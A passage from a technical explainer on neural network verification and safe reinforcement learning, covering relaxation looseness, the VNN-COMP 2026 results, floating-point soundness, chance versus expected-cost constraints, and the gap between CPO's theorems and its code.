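Adding these inequalities cancels x₂ and leaves a + b ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The triangles can therefore prove that the output stays below 3.5, while the separate bounds cannot.

The network also respects a limit of 2.5, but the triangles also fail to prove this. The relaxed problem returns a false alarm such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with a = b = 1.5, although both real neurons output 1 at that input. The verifier can remove the looseness by splitting the inputs according to the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both neurons are linear in each of the four cases, and the largest output across all four cases is 2. This method, called branch and bound, may have to examine up to 2ⁿ cases when n neurons are undecided.

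The relaxation gets looser with depth, because each layer starts from the enlarged outputs of the layer before. Suppose every layer copies a number x between −1 and 1 by computing max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). The copy always equals the original, but the triangles allow them to differ by as much as 0.5 after one layer, 0.83 after two, and 1.08 after three.

### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools still combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation, which carries upper and lower linear bounds through the network layer by layer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

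The largest network entered was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it accounted for only 18 cases, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The transformers for image recognition had about 70,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and the models classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The network verified in the language benchmark had about 4,000 parameters. It classified sentences that a separate language model had turned into 30 numbers, so the proof does not cover the language model.

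Verification can also get harder as a network gets better at its task. One benchmark in the competition came from image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. A wider version of one classifier had higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one (85.4% versus 83.5%), but fewer of its test images had a proof of correct classification under small changes (60.3% versus 66.0%). With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one.

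Tools that underestimate a network's output range work on any network they can run, but they do not give proofs. SobolBox, another competitor, estimates the range from sampled inputs and numerical optimisation. Its estimate lies inside the true range, so it may miss unsafe outputs. SobolBox's own description calls its safety verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

A sound method can still produce a false proof if its code has a bug. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. They hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

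### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers have to round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same network.

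*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' safety proofs. It recommends verifying the program that actually runs. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not contain enough detail for this. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same discrepancies for certificates that bound how fast a network's output can change.

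A proof that uses real-number arithmetic can still cover the rounded computation if it leaves a margin at least as large as a known bound on the rounding error. For example, if rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, proving that the real-number output stays below 2.999 guarantees that the computed output stays below 3. The error bound has to hold for the hardware and the order of operations in use. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, though verification is often much faster on a GPU.

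Numerical tolerances can also change which property is being checked. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly stricter version, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

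### One task solved by bounds and by samples

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) solves the same safety problem in both directions. It studies systems that move continuously under random disturbances, described by stochastic differential equations. Each system must reach a goal region before it enters an unsafe one, from any point in a given initial region.

The proof rests on a certificate, a neural network V that assigns a number to every state. V must meet four conditions:

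- it is never negative;
- it is at most 1 in the initial region;
- it is at least b in the unsafe region;
- its expected rate of change is negative everywhere outside the goal and unsafe regions.

A quantity that starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative and falls on average reaches b with probability at most 1/b. The system therefore reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/b. A 95% guarantee requires b = 20.

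The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so Hard-SAT, a method by Kong and colleagues, divides the state space into cells and computes bounds on V and its expected rate of change that hold throughout each cell. It adds up the worst violations these bounds allow in each cell and trains the network to reduce the sum. The bounds can overstate a violation but never understate it, so a sum of zero proves that the conditions hold everywhere. The method splits cells where the bounds still allow a violation and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a wide margin. If a network meets all the conditions with some margin, a fine enough division will prove it.

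The number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state space, so Kong and colleagues also tried a scenario program, which imposes the conditions only at randomly sampled states. They trained the network as usual, then froze every layer except the last. The conditions are linear in the remaining weights, so a linear program can find the weights that maximise b. Freezing the other layers also allowed them to use the scenario theorem, which would not apply if they optimised all the weights. Before they adjusted the last layer, the trained network violated at least one condition at a sampled state in every case study.

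The table compares the two routes for a pendulum and for geometric Brownian motion (GBM), in which disturbances grow with the state. The scenario runs used a million sampled states and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. Here ε bounds the probability that a new sampled state violates a condition.

| System | Cells for Hard-SAT | Time for Hard-SAT | Time for scenario program | ε for scenario program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
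| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 9,227 | 7 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.000056 |
| GBM, 2 dimensions | 607 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds | 0.00013 |
| GBM, 3 dimensions | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 0.00013 |
| GBM, 4 dimensions | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.000056 |
| GBM, 5 dimensions | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 0.000056 |
| GBM, 10 dimensions | not run | not run | 94 seconds | 0.00013 |

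Hard-SAT ran on a desktop with 128 GB of memory, while the scenario program used a single processor thread on a smaller machine. Hard-SAT was faster in the two-dimensional GBM problem, but in five dimensions it took more than 3,000 times as long as the scenario program. An earlier method that trains and then verifies ran out of memory in three dimensions. For the scenario program, ε depends on the number of weights in the last layer rather than on the dimension, which is why it is smaller in five dimensions than in three.

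Hard-SAT can also train the controller together with the certificate. For a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, this took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells. The resulting certificate proves that the aircraft completes the transition from near-hover to forward flight with probability at least 95%. Every simulated flight succeeded.

In ten dimensions, the scenario program returned a value of b that corresponds to a success probability of 99.9994%. Kong and colleagues state that this figure holds if the certificate's conditions are also satisfied in the small set of states that the theorem does not cover. The ε of 0.00013 is not a probability of failure, because a moving system passes through many states and may have to cross the uncovered set.

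That set can be large in ten dimensions. The state space is a cube with sides of 200, and the goal is a cube with sides of 50 at its centre. Kong and colleagues drew 70% of their samples from outside the initial, goal and unsafe regions, so each sample had a probability of only 0.00013 of landing in a shell about 17 units thick around the goal. The initial region lies outside this shell, so every successful path would have to cross it. The theorem does not rule out that the conditions fail there, although nothing in the experiments suggests that they do. Ten times as many samples would reduce the possible thickness to about 9 units, but no finite number would reduce it to zero.

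## When safe reinforcement learning limits average cost instead of the chance of harm

In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm low. That measure is usually an average, not the probability that a run goes wrong. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the policy observes a state s and picks an action a, and chance determines the next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each step also brings a reward r(s, a) and a safety cost c(s, a), which is never negative. The learner solves

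maximise E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

Each sum runs over one rollout, and the expectations average over all the rollouts the policy could produce. Many algorithms multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less.

### What a limit on average cost implies

Suppose a warehouse robot makes runs of 500 steps, each step in a forbidden zone costs 1, and the limit on expected cost is d = 1. One policy enters the zone for one step in every run. Another avoids the zone in 99% of runs but gets stuck there for 100 steps in the remaining 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, so the CMDP accepts both, even though the first policy enters the zone in 100% of runs and the second in only 1%. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) make the same point in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement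 Learning* and conclude that CMDPs often do not suit tasks such as driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

Markov's inequality gives the most that an expected-cost limit can guarantee by itself. If a non-negative total cost C has a mean of at most d, then

P(C ≥ a) ≤ d/a for every a > 0.

With d = 1, the robot spends 20 or more steps in the zone in at most 5% of runs. For a = 1 the bound is 100%, so the robot could enter the zone in every run and still meet the limit.

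Some applications count a run as harmful only when its total cost C exceeds a limit d. To guarantee P(C > d) ≤ ε through Markov's inequality, the learner has to lower the limit on average cost from d to εd. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) tested this stricter limit in a simulated power grid with one battery. The total overload could exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs, so the average had to stay below 0.045. With the true transition probabilities, the best policy under the stricter limit earned 4.455, compared with 4.464 under the chance constraint. The difference was larger when the learner had to estimate the transition probabilities. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, a method that used the chance constraint directly found its best policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method, which added a margin for estimation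 error, returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples.

### Charging for every unsafe step

An expected-cost limit is a safe approximation of the chance constraint when each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. By the union bound, the probability that a run contains an unsafe step is at most the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting that expected number to ε therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most ε.

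*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) states this result in terms of the fraction of time the system spends in safe states. For a run of n steps, the average safe fraction must be at least 1 − ε/n. With 500 steps and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 99.998%. If a planner instead treats the 1% target as a share of time and requires only 99%, the constraint allows five unsafe steps in every run.

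The strict limit is a safe approximation of the chance constraint, because every policy with at most 0.01 expected unsafe steps satisfies the constraint. The loose limit is a relaxation, because every policy that satisfies the constraint has at most 5 expected unsafe steps. Chen and colleagues use these relationships to show that the strict limit reduces the best reward by at most λε(n − 1)/n, where λ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the permitted unsafe fraction grows. The result assumes that the learner can represent every possible policy, at least approximately.

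The longer violations last, the more the strict limit reduces the allowed probability of entering the zone. If the robot typically spends 20 steps there after entering, a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps means the probability of entering can be at most 0.05%, a twentieth of what the planner was ready to accept. There may be no policy that meets the limit. Paternain and colleagues guarantee a solution only if some policy has a violation probability of at most ε/n over the whole run, which is 0.002% here.

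Counting only the first unsafe step as a cost removes the looseness, because the expected cost then equals the violation probability. This requires adding one bit to the state to record whether the run has already been unsafe. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known way to turn a joint chance constraint into an ordinary CMDP. However, after the first violation, the constraint no longer discourages further ones.

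### How discounting weakens the guarantee

The union-bound argument requires every unsafe step to count in full. With γ = 0.99, a violation at the last of 500 steps counts for only 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.0066. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what remains of the guarantee. They write δ for the violation level that appears here as ε. Their cost is 1 − ε/n for an unsafe step and −ε/n for a safe one, and the expected discounted total must be at most zero. If U_t is 1 when step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, this condition means

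E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ (ε/n) Σ γ^t, with both sums from t = 0 to n − 1.

Every weight γ^t is at least γ^{n−1}, so dividing the left side by γ^{n−1} gives an upper bound on the expected number of unsafe steps. The union bound then yields their Proposition 4:

P(the run contains an unsafe step) ≤ εκ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γ^{n−1}).

Without discounting, κ equals 1 and the original guarantee returns. The factor grows quickly once the run is much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps:

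| Steps per run | γ | κ(γ) | Guaranteed limit for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.999 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.99 | 29.9 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | about 2,290 | none |

A policy can satisfy the constraint and still fail with a probability of almost 30%, so the figure does not come from a loose proof. For ε = 0.01, 500 steps and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.00199. A policy that is safe until the last step and then fails with probability 29.9% has an expected discounted violation of 0.299 × 0.0066, which is also 0.00199. A policy that can fail only at the first step may fail with a probability of at most 0.2%. The discounted constraint is therefore five times stricter than the 1% target for failures at the first step and thirty times looser for failures at the last. It changes from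 stricter to looser at about step 160.

Mestres and colleagues also say that the excess over ε is of order εn(1 − γ). This is correct for a fixed number of steps as γ approaches 1, but inaccurate at γ = 0.99. Their explicit version is about εn(1 − γ)/2 divided by γ^{n−1}. Leaving out the division by γ^{n−1} would give an excess of 2.5 percentage points in the 500-step example, when the true worst case is 29. In their humanoid experiments, with 500 steps, γ = 0.99 and a target of 10%, εκ is about 3, which doesn't limit a probability because it is above 1. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

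Dividing the constant ε/n in the cost by κ restores the target exactly, but it lowers the permitted discounted violation from 0.00199 to 0.000066. The constraint then allows a 1% probability of failure at the last step but only 0.0066%, about one run in 15,000, at the first. Removing the discount from the safety cost would avoid this uneven treatment, but Mestres and colleagues kept γ below 1, together with a smoothed version of the cost, because it worked better in practice.

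Tasks with no fixed end have a related problem. Paternain and colleagues guarantee safety only up to a time T that the planner chooses in advance, and they limit the discounted fraction of time spent unsafe to εγ^T(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this limit halves with every 69 steps added to T.

### Learning with the chance constraint itself

A learner can avoid these conversions by constraining the violation probability directly, but it then receives much less feedback. Chen and colleagues derived how the probability of a safe run changes with the policy's parameters θ:

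∇P(safe run) = E[G · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)].

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and G is 1 if every step of the run is safe and 0 otherwise. In effect, the learner makes the actions from safe runs more likely. A run with one unsafe step contributes nothing, even if the other 499 actions were good. If an untrained robot stays safe at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, only 0.66% of its runs, or about one in 150, are safe and contribute to learning.

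Chen and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which replaces the part of G that concerns the future with a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe from the next step on. Every step before the first violation then contributes, although errors in the estimate can bias the result. They tested both versions on a simulated lunar lander that had to stay below a speed limit for the whole run with 95% probability. The average share of safe runs was 84.3% without a constraint, 89.0% with a constraint on cumulative cost, 93.3% with the simple gradient and 95.3% with the learned estimate. In a car navigation task, the second version was safe in 99.1% of runs and earned almost twice the reward of the cumulative constraint, which was safe in 89.4%.

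The safety theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It guarantees that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies produced during training, eventually reaches the target. Policies that alternated between 90% and 100% safety would meet a 95% target, even if the last one, which the planner uses, was only 90% safe. The proof also assumes that the learner nearly solves a full optimisation problem between changes to the penalty weight, while in the experiments it made a single update.

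Mestres and colleagues had less success with the direct constraint. They report that it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse, and they went back to assigning a cost to each unsafe step.

The other difficulty is that a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often on average it visits each state and takes each action there, does not determine its probability of violation. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a CMDP with finitely many states and known transition probabilities is a linear program. Violation probability also depends on whether unsafe visits fall in the same run or in different ones. The two warehouse policies spend the same average time in the zone, but one enters it a hundred times as often. Lu and Yi note that the set of policies that satisfy a chance constraint is generally non-convex.

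Their own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state. A run starts with budget d, each step subtracts its discounted cost, and the run counts as a violation if the budget becomes negative. Let q(s, b, t) be the probability of a violation from state s with budget b at step t. At the end of the run, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards,

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, t + 1),

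where the sum covers all possible next states s′, a is the policy's action, and b′ is the budget after paying for it. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and every charge up, and reserve part of the budget for costs after the last step they track. All of these changes can only raise the calculated probability.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner samples next states for every state and action. For each pair, it forms a set of distributions close to the observed frequencies, and at each step of the calculation it uses the one that makes q largest. With confidence 1 − β, these sets contain all the true distributions, so the resulting limits on violation probability hold for every policy in the class at once. The learner can therefore pick a policy after seeing the data without needing fresh samples to test it.

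The number of samples required for S states and A actions is, up to constants and logarithms,

SA · [1/((1 − γ)³η²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where η is the permitted loss of reward and ρ is the safety margin of the policy used for comparison. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The term with η is the same as for learning without any constraint, so the chance constraint adds only the term with ρ, which grows much more slowly as γ approaches 1.

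Lu and Yi show that computing the best deterministic policy exactly is NP-hard. Their theorem assumes both access to a solver that can do the planning and a small, known limit on how many states can follow each action. The table needs an entry for every combination of state, budget and time, and each additional safety rule multiplies the number of budgets. Their version for policies trained by gradient descent tests the final policy on fresh runs instead of using the table to certify it, and returns "unresolved" if the policy fails.

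### Spending the permitted failures to save cost

Even an exact solution to the chance-constrained problem can produce behaviour its designer did not intend. Schmid and colleagues studied a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area. It had to succeed with probability at least 0.6 while moving as little as possible. The standard formulation minimises average movement over all runs, including failed ones. A failed run involves the least movement when the robot stays near the start, and under the resulting policy it did so in roughly 40% of runs. In the rest it took a long, safe route.

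For example, suppose a safe delivery has a cost of 16 and giving up has a cost of 1. Delivering safely in 60% of runs and giving up in the rest then has an average cost of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 1 = 10. If a risky shortcut also succeeds in 60% of runs, with a cost of 14 when it succeeds and 7 when it fails, its average cost is 11.2. The optimiser therefore rejects the shortcut, even though each successful delivery would have a lower cost.

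Schmid and colleagues propose minimising the cost of safe runs only, arguing that a drone's battery use doesn't matter if it crashes. The table shows average costs from 1,000 simulations of each policy in four layouts, with both formulations solved by dynamic programming.

| Layout | Standard: all runs | Standard: unsafe runs | Standard: safe runs | Safe-only: all runs | Safe-only: unsafe runs | Safe-only: safe runs |
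|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with slit | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

The standard policies have a lower average cost over all runs because their failed runs incur almost no cost. The new formulation reduces the cost of successful runs by 1% to 24%, and its failures come from risky manoeuvres that went wrong. In the layout with a slit, Schmid and colleagues also varied the required level of safety. Under the standard formulation, accepting more risk only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed at the start, without lowering the cost of successful deliveries.

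Ignoring the cost of unsafe runs would let the optimiser lower its objective by making expensive runs crash. Schmid and colleagues instead give every run a weight between 0 and 1, which the optimiser chooses along with the policy. The weight multiplies both the run's cost and its contribution to the safety requirement. Unsafe runs and very expensive safe runs both get weight 0, so the optimiser gains nothing by making the expensive ones crash. The weight depends only on the final state, the accumulated cost and whether the run was safe, so adding the accumulated cost to the state turns the problem into a CMDP.

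Solving this exact reformulation on a computer requires another approximation. Dynamic programming divides the continuous state space into cells, and Schmid and colleagues bound the resulting loss of safety. The bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the noise and the 0.2-wide cells in their two-dimensional example, the bound is in the thousands, and any value above 0.6 is already uninformative. The evidence that these policies are about 60% safe therefore comes from the simulations.

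Reinforcement learning can handle more dimensions but gave worse results here. The reward for safety arrives only at the end of a successful run, so the learner needed three-stage training, which took 91 to 132 minutes. In three of the four layouts, its safe runs had higher costs than those of the standard policy computed by dynamic programming. In the layout with a slit, it never learned to use the shortcut.

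Whether the standard behaviour is a fault depends on the application. Schmid and colleagues give the example of an office that warms to 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day. The violation is reversible, and the owner may want to allow it now and then to save energy.

### Why expected cost remains the usual choice

An expected-cost limit gives the learner feedback at every unsafe step, and standard algorithms can treat the cost as a second reward. Unlike a chance constraint, it also reflects how severe the harm is, which matters for motor wear or pollutant exposure.

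There is also a theoretical reason. The usual algorithms replace the constraint with a penalty and maximise

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

for some weight λ ≥ 0. The maximum is never below the best reward that the constraint allows, and for non-convex problems it may stay above it for every λ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that for CMDPs the best λ closes this gap completely. The reason is that a planner can toss a coin before each run to decide which of two policies to use, and the averages of reward and cost then lie on the straight line between those of the two policies. The combinations of average reward and cost that the planner can achieve therefore form a convex set. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a CMDP is no harder to solve than an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, apart from the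 relatively simple task of finding λ. For the chance constraint on a whole run, without the extra bit in the state, Chen and colleagues could prove only that the gap is at most λε(n − 1)/n, the same expression as for the sacrificed reward.

The duality result holds only approximately with a neural network policy, and the 2019 paper warns that it does not guarantee the problem can be solved, since maximising the penalised objective may be hard. The result can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must perform well in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the duality gap disappears only when the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single value.

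Even with no gap and the right λ, the learner may learn the wrong policy. Suppose a fast policy has reward 10 and cost 2, a cautious one has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is d = 1. The best solution is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin before each run, which gives an average reward of 5. At the matching weight, λ = 5, the penalised objective equals 5 for both policies and every mixture of them. An algorithm that maximises this objective may therefore return the fast policy, whose average cost is twice the limit.

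## From the theorem to the code in constrained policy updates

Even a limit on average cost is hard to enforce while a policy is still learning. The learner changes the policy in many small updates, and before each one it has to predict the cost of a policy it has not yet run. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) derives an update that provably keeps every policy in training within the limit. It then replaces this update with a faster one that has a weaker bound, and approximates that one to make it practical to compute. The resulting algorithm, CPO, is still a common baseline, and many later methods have gone from theorem to code in a similar way.

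### An update with a proof

CPO predicts costs from the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the change in expected future cost if the current policy π takes action a in state s once and then returns to its usual behaviour. Let J_C(π) be the expected total discounted cost of π. For any new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average covers the states and actions that π′ would produce. The learner has no runs of π′, so it uses the states that π visits instead. This gives a surrogate, a quantity that the learner estimates from the current policy's data and uses in place of the true cost.

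Suppose a warehouse robot passes a side aisle early in a run of 500 steps. Under the current policy, the robot turns into the aisle with probability 0.01. Once there, it enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.01 and gets stuck for 100 steps, each with a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.01. An update raises both probabilities to 0.11, so the expected cost becomes 0.11 × 0.11 × 100 = 1.21. The surrogate evaluates each change with the other probability still at 0.01, and predicts 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.21. With a limit of 0.25, the learner would accept a policy whose expected cost is almost five times the limit.

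Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on this error:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + √2 · γ · A_max · √D / (1 − γ)².

The average now covers the states that π visits. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in those states. A_max is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions.

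The proven update requires the whole right-hand side to be at most the limit d, which makes it a safe approximation of the cost limit. It also subtracts a similar error term from the predicted reward. If the first policy meets the limit, every later one does too, and the expected reward never falls. However, the proof assumes exact averages and a known A_max. Sampled runs give only estimates of the averages and no information about A_max in states the robot has never visited.

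### Larger steps with a weaker bound

The error term is very large when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, it equals about 14,000 × √D. If the current policy's cost is 1 below the limit and the surrogate predicts no change in cost, D can be at most 0.000000005. Achiam and colleagues expected steps limited in this way to be too small in practice.

CPO therefore drops the error term and requires only that the surrogate cost be at most d. A separate condition, D ≤ δ, keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one. Proposition 2 of the paper states what remains of the guarantee:

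J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · A_max / (1 − γ)².

The table shows the permitted excess over d for A_max = 1 and costs between 0 and 1 per step.

| γ | Largest possible total cost | Permitted excess at δ = 0.01 | δ needed for an excess of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,630 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

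At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the theorem allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400, although no policy can have a total cost above 100. Reducing the excess to 1 requires a trust region about two million times smaller. The action probabilities of the old and new policies could then differ by only 0.005 percentage points on average, compared with up to 7 points at δ = 0.01. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10.

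A_max is 1 in all these figures. If the policy changed only slightly in every state, A_max would shrink along with δ, but the trust region limits only the average change. The bound is also a worst case that real systems are unlikely to approach. Still, the trust region does not prevent the error in the aisle example. The robot makes 500 decisions in a run and the update changes only two of them, so D is about 0.0003, far below 0.01.

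### What the code computes

Neural networks have too many weights for even the trust-region problem to be solved exactly. CPO therefore uses linear approximations of the surrogate reward and cost around the current weights, and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. With a single cost limit, this simpler problem has an explicit solution. The solution involves the inverse of a matrix with one row per weight, so the code uses an iterative method that avoids computing it.

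The resulting step may exceed the limits on surrogate cost or divergence, so a line search shortens it until the sampled estimates of both are within those limits. If no step inside the trust region can bring the approximate cost down to its limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost without regard to reward. No theorem bounds how many recovery steps the policy will need.

A successful line search shows only that the surrogate cost is within the limit on the sampled runs. The same runs determined the direction of the step, so they are likely to make the new policy look better than it is. Proposition 2 assumes an exact solution with exact averages, so it doesn't apply to the code. The abstract's "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" therefore apply to the trust-region update, not to the program that produced the results.

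Achiam and colleagues knew about these gaps and added a safety margin. In most experiments, they trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and added that probability to the cost of each step. They report that this almost completely offset the approximation errors. For the more complex robots, they also had to adjust how the code estimated cost advantages, because one standard setting led to unsafe steps.

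With these measures, CPO worked well in simulation, keeping the adjusted cost close to the limit for a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. Fixed penalties were much harder to set. For the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward.

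### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, adjust the penalty weight λ automatically. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. The learner improves the policy for the current price and then updates the price:

λ ← max(λ + η(J_C(π) − d), 0),

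where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The zero duality gap of a CMDP guarantees only that a suitable multiplier λ exists. The update rule also limits costs, because each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost. After K updates, the average excess over all K policies is therefore at most λ/(ηK), which goes to zero as K grows if λ stays bounded.

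The last policy can still be bad. In the earlier example, the limit is 1, the fast policy has reward 10 and cost 2, and the cautious policy has reward 0 and cost 0. At λ = 4.5, the fast policy has the higher penalised reward. With η = 1, its excess cost of 1 raises λ to 5.5, where the cautious policy is better. The cautious policy's cost is 1 below the limit, so λ returns to 4.5 and the cycle repeats forever. The average reward is 5 and the average cost is 1, which is optimal. But whenever training stops, the planner has either a policy whose cost is twice the limit or one with no reward.

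A planner could achieve the average result by saving every policy and picking one at random before each run, but people usually deploy a single policy, often the last.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses the delay in adjusting λ. After the cost crosses the limit, λ takes time to rise, and the policy stays unsafe in the meantime. Later, λ may be too high, which makes the policy overcautious. CSPO adds a temporary extra penalty during violations. The penalty is smaller when the cost changes steeply with the policy's weights, because a small correction is then enough. Belouadah and colleagues report that, in navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO returned to safety faster and earned higher rewards within the limit than competing methods.

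They also prove that the extra penalty doesn't change which solutions of the constrained problem meet the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. But the code optimises a different objective, which uses the clipped surrogate from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a popular learning algorithm that limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of an action. For costs, clipping can only raise the surrogate estimate, which is cautious, but it doesn't correct the error in the aisle example because the states still come from the old policy.

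### Guarantees for the last policy

Researchers have recently tried to extend the theory to the policy that people actually deploy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that stops the cycling with two changes. The learner receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how random its choices are, and it shrinks λ slightly at each update.

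Suppose the robot in the example chooses between fast and cautious behaviour at its first step. The bonus makes the probability of the fast choice change smoothly with λ instead of jumping between 0 and 1. For τ = 0.01 and small enough steps, λ settles very close to 5, and the final policy chooses the fast behaviour with probability 0.525. Its reward is 5.25, and its cost of 1.05 exceeds the limit by 0.05. This excess equals τλ, so a smaller τ reduces it. A planner can also remove it by lowering the limit beforehand.

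According to Tran and colleagues, Ding and colleagues proved in 2023 that a method of this kind converges to a good final policy when the transition probabilities are known. Müller and colleagues extended the result in 2024 to learners that have to explore, but only for problems small enough to list every state in a table. Tran and colleagues cover larger problems, including ones where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. With high probability, the final policy earns close to the best reward and is close to the limit.

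The new analysis also needs far fewer samples. In the tabular case, the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of 1/error, down from the fourteenth in the earlier analysis, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of episodes by 64 instead of about 16,000. The required number of episodes still grows extremely fast with episode length. In the version that reuses old data, doubling the number of steps per episode can multiply it by about 65,000, even if the policy class can represent every update exactly. If it can't, the guarantee also includes the cube root of the approximation error, multiplied by a factor that grows with episode length. An approximation error of 0.001 therefore contributes 0.1 times that factor.

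The theorem requires a finite set of actions and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint by a margin. Over 15,000 updates on a small artificial problem, the method oscillated much less than the version without the two changes. Tran and colleagues leave continuous actions and neural networks to future work, so their result does not yet cover the robots in this section.

### Language models and learned costs

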